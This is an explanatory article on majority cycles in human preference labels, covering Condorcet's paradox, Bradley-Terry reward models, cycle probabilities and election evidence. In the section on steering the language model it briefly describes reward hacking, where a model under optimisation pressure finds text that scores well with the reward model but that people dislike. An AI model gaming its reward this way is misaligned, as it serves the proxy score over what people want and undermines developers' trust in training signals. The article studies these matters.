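# Majority cycles in human preference labels and what scalar reward models do with them

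## From annotators' choices to a reward score

A reward model is a program that gives each of a language model's responses a single number, meant to indicate how much people would like that response. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use its numbers to adjust the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, GPT-4 and Claude were trained this way.

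People who compare responses often disagree, and giving each response a single score means settling their disagreements. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions, has dealt with such problems since the eighteenth century. One of its oldest findings is the majority cycle, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A.

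### Preference labels

A preference label is one annotator's recorded choice between two responses to the same prompt. Developers ask for comparisons because most people can tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot, and asks which is better. Developers fall back on preferences in cases like this, where neither response is correct or incorrect.

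The method started outside language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer. They could pick a clip or call the two equally good, which the researchers stored as half a vote for each. If they said they couldn't compare the clips, the researchers dropped the pair.

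Later interfaces differ in what they let annotators express. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale, from the early work on Claude, that has no tie, so annotators must favor one response. Whatever the scale, nearly everyone reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards the strength of the preference.

A well-documented early case in language is InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four responses yield 6 and nine yield 36. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts. To save money, the team had only one contractor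 label most comparisons.

### Fitting the reward

A scalar reward model outputs one number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. It starts as a language model. Ouyang and colleagues took one with 6 billion parameters, removed the final layer, and trained the rest to output this number. When the prompt is fixed, we write r(y).

Nobody supplies the right value of r(y). The labels record only who won, so training needs a rule that connects two rewards with a choice between them. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

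chance of preferring y to y′ = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function. It turns any reward gap, positive or negative, into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose response A has reward 3 and response B has reward 2. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 percent, of annotators will choose A. A gap of 2 gives about 88 percent, and a gap of 0 gives an even split. A share of 73 percent means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the reward gap is the log-odds of choosing A over B. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one defeats the other.

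Adding 10 to both rewards leaves every prediction the same, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

Training looks for rewards that make the recorded labels probable. For each label, the logistic loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

When A's reward is one point above B's, each label favouring A adds 0.31 to the total loss and each label favouring B adds 1.31. If A and B were the only responses and 73 of 100 labels favoured A, the loss would be smallest at a gap of about 1, where the predicted share equals the observed one. With three or more responses, each reward is used in several comparisons, so the model may be unable to match every observed share as it can for a single pair.

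### Steering the language model

In the last stage the language model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model toward responses that score higher. Pushed too far, this goes wrong. The reward model is only a proxy fitted to a limited set of comparisons, and a language model under pressure to raise the score can find text that scores well and that people dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the standard form, training maximises

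average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref).

Here π is the language model being trained and π_ref is the starting model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving π away from π_ref.

Raheja and Pochhi state the exact solution to this objective. The best π gives each response its old probability times exp(r(y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. For the same reward gap of 1 between A and B, training multiplies the odds of A against B by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that optimisation can magnify reward errors that look minor at the fitting stage. When the penalty is weak, it matters a great deal which response scores highest, because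 the language model gives that response almost every time.

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the labels in one step, using a reward implied by the model's own probabilities. DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, so it also assigns one number to each response.

### Shares, majorities and tournaments

Checking whether the rewards represent what people prefer requires a description of the group's preferences that does not assume a reward. Halpern and colleagues treat each label as a sample from a population of annotators. The preference share P(y, y′) is the fraction of that population that prefers response y to response y′. Annotators who are indifferent count half toward each response, so P(y, y′) and P(y′, y) always sum to 1.

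The majority margin of y over y′ is P(y, y′) minus P(y′, y). If 60 percent prefer A to B and 40 percent prefer B to A, the margin of A over B is 0.2 and the margin of B over A is −0.2. The majority relation places y above y′ whenever the margin is positive, however large the margin is, so it treats a 51 percent majority the same as a 99 percent majority.

A majority relation is transitive if, whenever a majority prefers y to y′ and a majority prefers y′ to y″, a majority also prefers y to y″. If there are no ties, a transitive majority relation is a ranking of the responses from best to worst.

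The relation can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each response and an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser. If every pair has exactly one arrow, the graph is called a tournament, as in round-robin sport. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein note in their handbook chapter *Tournament Solutions* that an odd number of voters with strict rankings always produces a tournament, since they cannot split evenly. A response that wins a majority against every other response is called a Condorcet winner. There may be no Condorcet winner, but there is never more than one, because two would each have to beat the other.

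Real label data seldom form a complete tournament. An even number of annotators can split equally, which leaves a pair without an arrow. In parts of *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) assume there are no ties, on the grounds that a more precise comparison would break them. Missing comparisons are the bigger obstacle, because a hundred responses to one prompt make 4,950 pairs, and a language model can write far more than a hundred responses. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (2025) uses the term partial tournament for a graph in which some pairs have no arrow. In such a graph, a pair on which the annotators split equally looks the same as a pair nobody compared, though only the split reflects the group's preferences.

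Even when a pair has an arrow, the arrow may not match the majority's preference. If only one contractor labelled the pair, the arrow records that contractor's choice. Researchers mostly have to estimate the population's majority relation.

### Two readings of disagreement

The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. How we interpret their disagreement in the other 27.4 percent depends on what we think a label represents.

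On one reading, labels are noisy observations of a shared quality. One response really is better, and some annotators miss it because they are tired or careless, or because the call is close. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces the Bradley-Terry model this way, with a latent strength for each item and observed preferences as a noisy reflection of it. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 percent chance that a person answers at random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when one option is plainly better. If this reading is right, annotators are interchangeable and more labels bring the fitted reward closer to the true one. The reading is hard to dispute for questions with checkable answers.

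But people may also want different things. One annotator prefers short answers, another prefers thorough ones, and both label as they intend. Collecting more labels then measures the split more precisely but doesn't remove it. Fitting one reward to such labels combines the annotators' preferences, much as an election combines votes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling many evaluators' comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the resulting score depends on how developers sampled the comparisons, the assumed model of choice and the loss function. Ouyang and colleagues trained their own system on labels from contractors who were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they acknowledged that the average preference may be the wrong target for text that disproportionately affects a minority group.

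Real datasets presumably contain some of each. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, expertise and disagreement about values among the things that labels reflect. These influences are hard to separate in the usual data. Two randomly drawn annotators would agree 72.6 percent of the time if every pair of responses divided the population about 84 to 16, or if people were unanimous on about 45 percent of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest. In either case, we can't tell from the agreement rate whether the minority made a mistake or preferred the other response. Asking the same person twice would help, since a mistake is less likely to repeat than a preference, but datasets with one label per pair don't contain repeated judgments.

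Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the labels of contractors they had trained on with 72.4 percent accuracy, and those of the held-out group with 69.6 percent. So the models had learned more than the habits of particular contractors. But the drop would be just as small if each group contained the same mixture of conflicting tastes.

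If the Bradley-Terry model is true of the population, with a real quality behind each response, then a majority prefers the better response in every pair, barring exact ties. The majority relation is therefore transitive, and the best response is the Condorcet winner. If people want different things, none of this is guaranteed, and annotators who are each consistent can produce a majority cycle.

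Fitting the reward model gives every response a score, whether or not the majority preferences form a cycle. In the ideal case, these scores rank the responses in the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. Differences between scores add, so if A scores 1 higher than B and B scores 1 higher than C, then A scores 2 higher than C. The model then predicts that 88 percent of annotators will choose A over C, even if most of them actually choose C.

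## How consistent people produce a cyclic majority

A majority can prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A even when each person ranks the responses from best to worst. Each person's ranking is consistent, since anyone who puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, but different people make up the majority on each pair. Condorcet described the problem in 1785, and three people are enough to produce it.

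### Condorcet's three annotators

Suppose three annotators rank responses A, B and C as follows.

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B. Annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C. Annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each response loses to another by two votes to one, so there is no Condorcet winner. None of the annotators has made a mistake, and they would give the same answers if they labelled the pairs again.

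The three camps needn't be equal in size. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) treat the three rankings as annotator types, each of which can make up any share of the population. Everyone except type 2 prefers A to B, everyone except type 3 prefers B to C, and everyone except type 1 prefers C to A. The majorities form a cycle whenever each type makes up less than half the population. If the shares are 40, 35 and 25 percent, the majorities are 65 percent for A over B, 75 percent for B over C and 60 percent for C over A.

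The majorities in a cycle of three responses can't all exceed two thirds. No ranking can agree with all three of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so each person agrees with at most two, and the three preference shares add up to at most 2. Longer cycles allow bigger majorities. MacIver (2017), in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?*, extends Condorcet's profile to N people whose rankings of N responses are rotations of one another. A share of 1 − 1/N of the people then prefers each response to the next, which is 90 percent when there are ten responses.

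### The five-response example

Condorcet's profile treats A, B and C alike. The five-response example has the same cycle plus two other responses, D and E. None of its 300 annotators ranks D or E between any of A, B and C. For example, A, B and C could be detailed answers that differ in tone, D a short answer, and E a clumsier version of D.

| Annotators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 135 | D, E, {A, B, C} |
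| 138 | {A, B, C}, D, E |
| 15 | {A, B, C}, E, D |
| 12 | D, {A, B, C}, E |

In each row, a third of the annotators rank the bracketed items A, B, C; a third rank them B, C, A; and a third rank them C, A, B. For example, the top row contains 45 people who rank D, E, A, B, C; 45 who rank D, E, B, C, A; and 45 who rank D, E, C, A, B.

Counting each pair gives the number of annotators who prefer the response in the row to the response in the column:

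| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 200 | 100 | 153 | 165 |
| B | 100 | – | 200 | 153 | 165 |
| C | 200 | 100 | – | 153 | 165 |
| D | 147 | 147 | 147 | – | 285 |
| E | 135 | 135 | 135 | 15 | – |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 200 to 100. A, B and C each beat D by 153 to 147 and E by 165 to 135. D beats E by 285 to 15. Every response therefore loses to at least one other.

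The tournament's arrows omit much of the information in the counts. D loses three comparisons by a majority margin of only 0.02 each but beats E by 0.9. D is also the favourite of 147 annotators, while A, B and C are each the favourite of 51.

### Cycles with other causes

One person's choices can also form a cycle. An annotator might pick the more accurate of two responses when the difference is noticeable, and the shorter one otherwise. Suppose response X is slightly more accurate than Y, and Y is slightly more accurate than Z, but X is the longest and Z the shortest. The annotator notices no difference in accuracy between X and Y or between Y and Z, so they pick Y over X and Z over Y. The difference between X and Z is large enough to notice, so they pick X over Z.

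Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, reported consistent, predictable intransitive choices in experiments with specially constructed gambles. Psychologists still dispute the result. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, note that Tversky's statistics did not allow each participant to have a different true preference order. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reviewed Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences was still lacking.

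Majority cycles can occur however this dispute is resolved, since everyone in Condorcet's profile is consistent. Research on reward models sometimes confuses cycles in one person's preferences with cycles in a group's majority preferences. For example, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) cites Tversky's study of individuals to support cyclic patterns in feedback from mixed groups.

Chance can produce a cycle too. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model is true, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and a different annotator labels each pair. An annotator prefers A to B with probability 73 percent, B to C with probability 73 percent, and C to A with probability 12 percent. All three preferences occur together, forming a cycle, about 6.4 percent of the time. The opposite cycle is equally likely, so about 13 percent of such triples contain a cycle even though the population's majority preferences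 don't. More labels for each pair would remove these accidental cycles, but not the cycle in the five-response example.

A developer who assumes every cycle is an accident may delete real disagreement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a data pipeline that corrects or down-weights labels when they form cycles that contradict a trusted "gold" reward model. But a model that gives each response one score must contradict at least one label in any cycle, so we can't infer from its disagreement with a label whether an annotator made a mistake or a majority really prefers that response.

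### Any tournament can arise

Condorcet's cycle is one of many majority patterns that consistent people can produce. McGarvey (1953) proved in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* that for any tournament, meaning any choice of a winner for each pair of options, some group of people with ordinary rankings has exactly those majorities.

The proof adds two people for each arrow. Suppose an arrow runs from A to B, and the other responses are C, D and E. One person ranks them A, B, C, D, E from best to worst, and the other ranks them E, D, C, A, B. Both prefer A to B, but they disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel. Adding two such people for every arrow reproduces the whole tournament. With n responses there are n(n − 1)/2 arrows, so this takes n(n − 1) people. For five responses that means 20 people, and every majority is 11 to 9.

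Much smaller groups are enough. According to *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026), Stearns reduced the number to n + 2 in 1959, and by 1964 Erdős and Moser's work had helped establish that the number required grows only in proportion to n/log n. But very small panels cannot produce every tournament. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) gives a smallest tournament that no three voters can produce, which has eight alternatives. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) gives tournaments on 22 alternatives that no five voters can produce.

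A large enough group of consistent annotators can therefore produce any pattern of majority preferences. Their consistency does limit the size of the majorities. In a three-way cycle, for example, the three majorities cannot all exceed two-thirds.

### Every cycle contains a three-way cycle

A cycle can run through any number of responses, but in a tournament it is enough to look for cycles of three. Liu and colleagues prove this by supposing that the shortest cycle, y₁ → y₂ → … → yᵣ → y₁, has four or more members. If y₂ beats yᵣ, then y₁ → y₂ → yᵣ → y₁ is a cycle of three. If yᵣ beats y₂, then y₂ → y₃ → … → yᵣ → y₂ is a cycle with one fewer member. Both cases contradict the assumption that the original cycle was the shortest, so the shortest cycle must have three members.

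If yᵣ beats y₂, dropping y₁ leaves a shorter cycle that runs from y₂ along to yᵣ and back. If y₂ beats yᵣ, then y₁ → y₂ → yᵣ → y₁ is a cycle of three, which is also shorter. Both cases contradict the assumption that we started with the shortest cycle, so the shortest cycle has exactly three members. The five-response example has ten sets of three responses, and only A, B and C form a cycle.

The proof requires a winner between y₂ and yᵣ. If four people rank four responses, from best to worst, as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by three votes to one. But A ties with C, and B ties with D, so there is no cycle of three. A search through triples will also miss a cycle of four if nobody has compared A with C or B with D.

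### When opinions lie along a line

In the 1940s the economist Duncan Black showed that majority cycles cannot occur when preferences are single-peaked. Suppose the responses to a prompt differ only in length. Preferences are single-peaked if each annotator has a favourite length and likes a response less the further it is from that length, in either direction.

When an odd number of annotators are ordered by the length of their favourite responses, the middle annotator's favourite, M, is the Condorcet winner. The middle annotator and everyone whose favourite is longer than M prefer M to any shorter response, and together they form a majority. By the same reasoning, a majority prefers M to any longer response.

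This argument applies to any subset of the responses, including any three. In a three-way cycle, each response loses to one of the other two, so single-peaked preferences can't produce one. A tournament with no three-way cycles has no cycles of any length.

Condorcet's profile is not single-peaked however we arrange the responses on a line. One of the three has to go in the middle, and nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last. But A, B and C are each someone's last choice. The same is true inside the bracket of the five-response example, where 100 annotators rank A lowest of the three, 100 rank B lowest and 100 rank C lowest.

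Responses to an open-ended prompt differ in accuracy, tone and caution as well as length, so people's preferences probably aren't all single-peaked along one line. The majority relation may still be transitive. *Partial single-peakedness* (Feld and Grofman, 1986) discusses simulations that Niemi published in 1969, in which voters' rankings were drawn at random. The more of those rankings were single-peaked, the more likely the majority relation was to be transitive.

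### The odds of a cycle among random rankings

To calculate how likely a cycle is, we need an assumption about which rankings people hold. Social choice theorists have traditionally assumed an "impartial culture", in which each person is equally likely to hold any ranking, independently of everyone else.

Three responses can be ranked in six ways, so three annotators can hold 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. For A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, each of these three results needs at least two votes, or six in total. A ranking can support at most two of the results, so each annotator must support exactly two, and no two annotators can oppose the same one. Only Condorcet's three rankings meet these conditions, and three annotators can hold one each in six ways. The opposite cycle can also arise in six ways, so if all 216 combinations are equally likely, the probability of a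 cycle is 12/216, or about 5.6 percent.

In a very large electorate it rises to about 8.8 percent, a calculation that *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) traces to Guilbaud in 1952. Let x be +1 if A beats B and −1 if B beats A. Define y in the same way for B against C, and z for C against A. There is a cycle exactly when x, y and z are equal, and the expression

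(1 + xy + yz + zx)/4

is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The probability of a cycle is the average value of this expression. If the three majorities were independent coin flips, each product would average 0 and the probability would be one quarter.

When every voter ranks A, B and C, a majority for A over B makes a majority for B over C less likely, because only one of the three rankings that place A above B also places B above C. The same is true of the other pairs in the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A. If each majority is scored +1 when it follows this cycle and −1 when it goes the other way, the product of any two scores averages −(2/π) arcsin(1/3), or about −0.216, in a large electorate where all six rankings are equally likely. The three averages sum to −0.649, which lowers the probability of a cycle in either direction to (1 − 0.649)/4, or 8.8 percent.

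A majority cycle becomes more likely as the number of responses grows. In simulations from *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems* (2023), three voters with uniformly random rankings produced an intransitive majority 5.5 percent of the time with three alternatives, 17 percent with four, 33 percent with five and 49 percent with six. For large electorates, *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) cites an estimate that the chance of a fully transitive majority over k alternatives falls like exp(−k^(5/3)), up to a constant factor in the exponent.

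In a paper accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, Liu and colleagues formalized this tendency as a theorem about language models. If at least three annotators rank n responses uniformly at random, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂n) for positive constants c₁ and c₂.

For three annotators, the proof divides the n responses into separate groups of three. Each group independently forms a cycle with probability 1/18, so the probability that no group forms one is (17/18)^(n/3). A cycle therefore exists at least 85 percent of the time with 99 responses and at least 99.7 percent of the time with 300. The true probabilities are higher because the proof leaves out triples drawn from more than one group. Four annotators can't form a three-way cycle without a tie, so for them the proof uses groups of four responses and the four rotated rankings above.

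A second theorem drops the assumption that all rankings are equally likely. In what Liu and colleagues call the Luce model, each response has a positive weight. An annotator chooses which response to rank first with probability proportional to its weight, then chooses the next from the remaining responses in the same way until all are ranked. If every weight lies between fixed limits, a cycle again becomes nearly certain as the number of responses grows. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences accurately.

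### Whose cycles are they?

The Luce model is an odd basis for that conclusion, because a Bradley-Terry reward fits its population perfectly. If responses i and j have weights λᵢ and λⱼ, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator ranks i above j is λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ). *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) gives this formula, and *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) proves it as a lemma. If each response's reward is the logarithm of its weight, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. Liu and colleagues caution against confusing their model with the Plackett-Luce model, but their ranking formula is the same as the one *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) gives for Plackett-Luce.

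The population as a whole therefore has no majority cycle. The cycles in the theorem occur in a fixed panel of annotators drawn from that population. For example, if three responses have weights 4, 2 and 1, two thirds of the population prefer the first to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and four fifths prefer the first to the third. A panel of three still has a majority cycle about 2.5 percent of the time, but for a panel of 101 the chance is well below one in a thousand.

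The bound in the second theorem weakens in the same way as the panel grows. For panels of three, or of five or more, the probability of a cycle is at least

1 − exp(−(A²/6B²)^m × (n − 2)/3),

where m is the number of annotators and the weights lie between A and B. If the largest weight is twice the smallest, a panel of three needs about 29,000 responses before this formula guarantees a cycle with probability one half. A panel of eleven needs about three quadrillion. These figures describe the guarantee, and real panels would form cycles far sooner. But for any fixed set of responses with different weights, the probability of a cycle goes to zero as the panel grows.

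Liu and colleagues prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) incorrectly cites them as showing that this happens as the number of annotators grows.

Small panels such as InstructGPT's are common, which is a reason to take the theorems seriously. If the annotators are the people whose wishes matter, a cycle among them is a majority cycle, however it came about. But developers usually want annotators to represent a wider public. It then matters how likely a choice based on a sample is to match the population's majority preferences, which Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman study in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*. If the population follows the Luce model, a cycle in the panel is a sampling error.

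The limits on the weights also matter, because when thousands of responses have weights between A and B, many of them must be almost equally good. Small panels will often rank such responses in the wrong order, but the population is nearly indifferent between them.

A set of responses can contain a cycle even when most of its triples are transitive. A hundred responses contain 161,700 triples. If three annotators rank the responses uniformly at random, each triple has a 1/18 chance of being cyclic, so about 9,000 will be cyclic on average, and finding none would be very unlikely. The other 94 percent are transitive. The theorem guarantees that a cycle exists somewhere, but adding more responses doesn't change the expected share of cyclic triples.

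A cycle does less damage when a response outside it beats all the others. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51 to 53 percent of the vote, so a score that ranked the fourth highest would get the winner right. However, they also prove that such a response, called a Condorcet winner, becomes less likely to exist as the number of responses, n, grows. For a panel of three under the Luce model, the probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses about halves it. This is a stronger argument against scalar rewards than the existence of a cycle somewhere, but it concerns a fixed panel facing ever more responses, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that annotators typically rank only a few.

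### Uniform rankings as a worst case

Social choice theorists have long known that uniformly random rankings are unrealistic. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, proved that for three options and very large samples, these rankings also make a cycle most likely among populations whose majority relation is transitive, counting ties as compatible with either order. A very large sample from such a population can contain a cycle only when the population is evenly split on all three pairs. Among evenly split populations, uniform rankings give the highest probability of a cycle, 8.8 percent. Tsetlin and colleagues conjecture that the same holds for more options.

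The theorem excludes populations that already have a cycle, since large samples reproduce it. It also doesn't cover small samples, which can easily show a cycle that the population doesn't have. Suppose 51 percent of people rank A, B, C, while 24.5 percent rank B, C, A and 24.5 percent rank C, A, B. A is the Condorcet winner, beating B with 75.5 percent and C with 51 percent. In random samples of 101 people, C beats A about 42 percent of the time, and nearly all of those samples have a cycle. In samples of 10,001, C beats A about 2 percent of the time.

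In the five-response example, a sample of 101 annotators would very probably reproduce the cycle among A, B and C, because two thirds of the population agrees with each step. But only 51 percent of the population prefers A to D, and about 42 percent of such samples would reverse that majority.

*Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles* (List 2001) describes how sensitive the probability of a cycle is to the assumption that all rankings are equally common. With three options, if one ranking is very slightly more common and another slightly less common, the probability of a cycle typically approaches zero as the electorate grows. If the changes instead lean toward Condorcet's pattern, it approaches one. The 8.8 percent figure applies to a population balanced exactly between these outcomes.

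Under other assumptions, the population itself can be cyclic. If every way of dividing people among the six rankings is equally likely, 1/16 of populations have a majority cycle, and sampling more people does not remove it. List says that whether real populations resemble these is an empirical question. He thought the transitive case more plausible because searches for cycles in real votes had found so few.

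## How often cycles appear in preference data

Liu and colleagues derived their cycle probabilities from assumptions about which rankings people hold. Measuring how often majorities form cycles in practice requires labels from real annotators, and most preference datasets lack the necessary labels.

### What the data must contain

A majority cycle involves at least three responses to the same prompt. Annotators must compare every pair of the three, because a missing comparison could complete the cycle or break it. Each pair also needs several annotators to establish a majority. With 30 annotators per pair, three responses require 90 labels for one prompt.

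Preference datasets commonly have two responses and one label per prompt, which can't show a cycle. Even when a prompt has more responses, usually at most one person labels each comparison, as *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) notes. InstructGPT's contractors ranked whole sets of responses, but one person's ranking never contains a cycle, however much other people disagree. If several people ranked the same set, a researcher could count the majority on each pair and see any cycle.

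Numerical ratings can also reveal cycles if the researcher turns each person's ratings into a ranking before counting majorities. Averaging the ratings first hides any cycle, because averages always rank the responses in a single order.

Upvotes, like averages, can't reveal majority cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preference labels for long answers to questions. More than 95 percent come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the dataset counts a comment as preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher score. If A has a higher score than B, and B has a higher score than C, then C can't have a higher score than A, so these labels can't form a cycle even if the voters' majority preferences do.

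### How chance mimics a cycle

When a different annotator labels each pair, the labels can form a cycle even when the population's majority preferences don't, as in the earlier Bradley-Terry example. How often this happens depends on the size of the majorities. If 70 percent of people prefer A to B, 70 percent prefer B to C and 80 percent prefer A to C, one label per pair will form a cycle in either direction with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, which is 17 percent.

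The table shows how this rate changes with more independent labels per pair. It also compares the rate with those for an evenly split population and for the cycle among A, B and C in the five-response example.

| Population | 1 label per pair | 3 labels | 11 labels | 101 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive (0.7, 0.7, 0.8) | 17% | 11% | 1.6% | under 0.1% |
| Evenly split on all three pairs | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
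| Real cycle, two thirds on each pair | 33% | 42% | 68% | over 99% |

With one label per pair, a real cycle is hard to tell from an accidental one. More labels per pair help, except when the population is evenly split. A dataset full of nearly equal responses will contain many cycles even if none of them reflects a real majority.

These figures apply when different people label each pair. If the same people label all three pairs and each person answers consistently, cycles appear by chance at most 8.8 percent of the time with the uniformly random rankings discussed earlier, compared with 25 percent here.

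Even with only one label per pair, a large dataset can help test the Bradley-Terry model. If the model is true, independent labels form a cycle in at most 25 percent of triples on average. A clearly higher rate over thousands of triples would be evidence against the model, though it wouldn't show which triples have a real cycle.

### Testing whether a cycle is real

A cycle among A, B and C is real only if all three majorities exist in the population. One way to test this is to calculate, for each pair, how often the labels would favor the same option at least as strongly if the population were evenly split. If that probability is below 5 percent for all three pairs, the cycle is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 labels per pair, this requires each majority to be at least 59 to 41.

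If each annotator ranks all three responses, a panel of fewer than 30 people can't pass this test. The three majorities in a cycle can't all exceed two thirds, and a two-thirds majority is too weak to pass in a panel that small. With 30 people, each majority must be 20 to 10. A researcher who searches thousands of triples needs a stricter threshold, because some triples will pass by chance.

Resampling is an alternative when the same people have judged every pair. The researcher draws a new panel of the same size from the original one, allowing repeats, and recounts the majority for each pair. The researcher repeats this thousands of times, and the share of panels that contain the cycle shows how much the cycle depends on who happened to be in the original panel.

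When each pair has only a few labels, the test has to cover the whole dataset. The researcher fits a model that rules out cycles in the underlying preferences, simulates as many labels from it as the real data contain for each pair, and counts the cycles that appear by chance. If the real data contain many more, the model is probably wrong. The simulation has to reproduce the near-ties in the real data, since those produce most of the chance cycles.

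### Human majorities

General searches have found no published count of majority cycles in human labels of language models' responses. Jahan and colleagues report cycle rates only for AI judges. A count might be possible in some of the public datasets PRISM, MultiPref, HelpSteer and Community Alignment, which contain several responses per prompt or several opinions per item. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, has far more votes, but its users write their own prompts. Pooling their votes therefore gives majorities between chatbots, which may differ from majorities between responses to one prompt.

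Datasets made to contain cycles don't show how common cycles are in other preference data. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests reward models on sets of 216 to 363 cyclic examples. It builds these sets by switching criteria between pairs, for instance comparing A with B on honesty and B with C on helpfulness, and keeping only the triples that form a cycle.

The best evidence about human majorities comes from elections. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) analyzes surveys taken after 253 elections in 59 countries. About 1,730 people per election rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and the researchers converted each person's ratings into a ranking, allowing ties. All 212 parliamentary elections and 40 of the 41 presidential elections had a Condorcet winner; the exception was Peru in 2011. Of 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, 5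 (0.06 percent) formed a cycle.

Barbaro and Kurella then resampled the respondents 10,000 times for each election. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, no resample produced a cycle that left no winner. Peru's presidential cycle appeared in only about a quarter of its resamples, and it disappeared when the researchers weighted respondents to correct for underrepresented groups.

Narrow majorities didn't produce cycles either. Among the 938 Dutch respondents in 2017, the conservative VVD beat GreenLeft by 376 to 368 and lost to the centrist D66 by 327 to 342. Reversing both results would create a cycle, since D66 also beat GreenLeft. But only about 50 respondents ranked GreenLeft first, VVD second and D66 third, the only order that favors both reversals. A resample would reverse both results only if it drew many more of these respondents and few extra people with other views. This is why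 a panel that judges every pair produces fewer accidental cycles than different annotators for each pair.

Voters' rankings mostly followed ideology, and few people ranked the party in the middle last, which makes preferences nearly single-peaked. Because the ratings usually had two or three underlying dimensions, the elections also show that disagreement along several dimensions needn't produce a cycle. But responses to a prompt may have no shared dimension as strong as left and right, so cycles could be more common among them.

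Cycles may not be the most frequent problem for a single score. Barbaro and Kurella found that 6.6 percent of the winners under the Borda count were not Condorcet winners. A reward model that ranks responses as the Borda count does could therefore give the highest score to a response that loses to another by majority, even when there is no cycle.

### One person's labels

Researchers need to repeat the questions to interpret a cycle in one person's labels. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68 percent of the time, rising to 73.9 percent when they had first called it much better and falling to 58.6 percent when they had called it slightly better.

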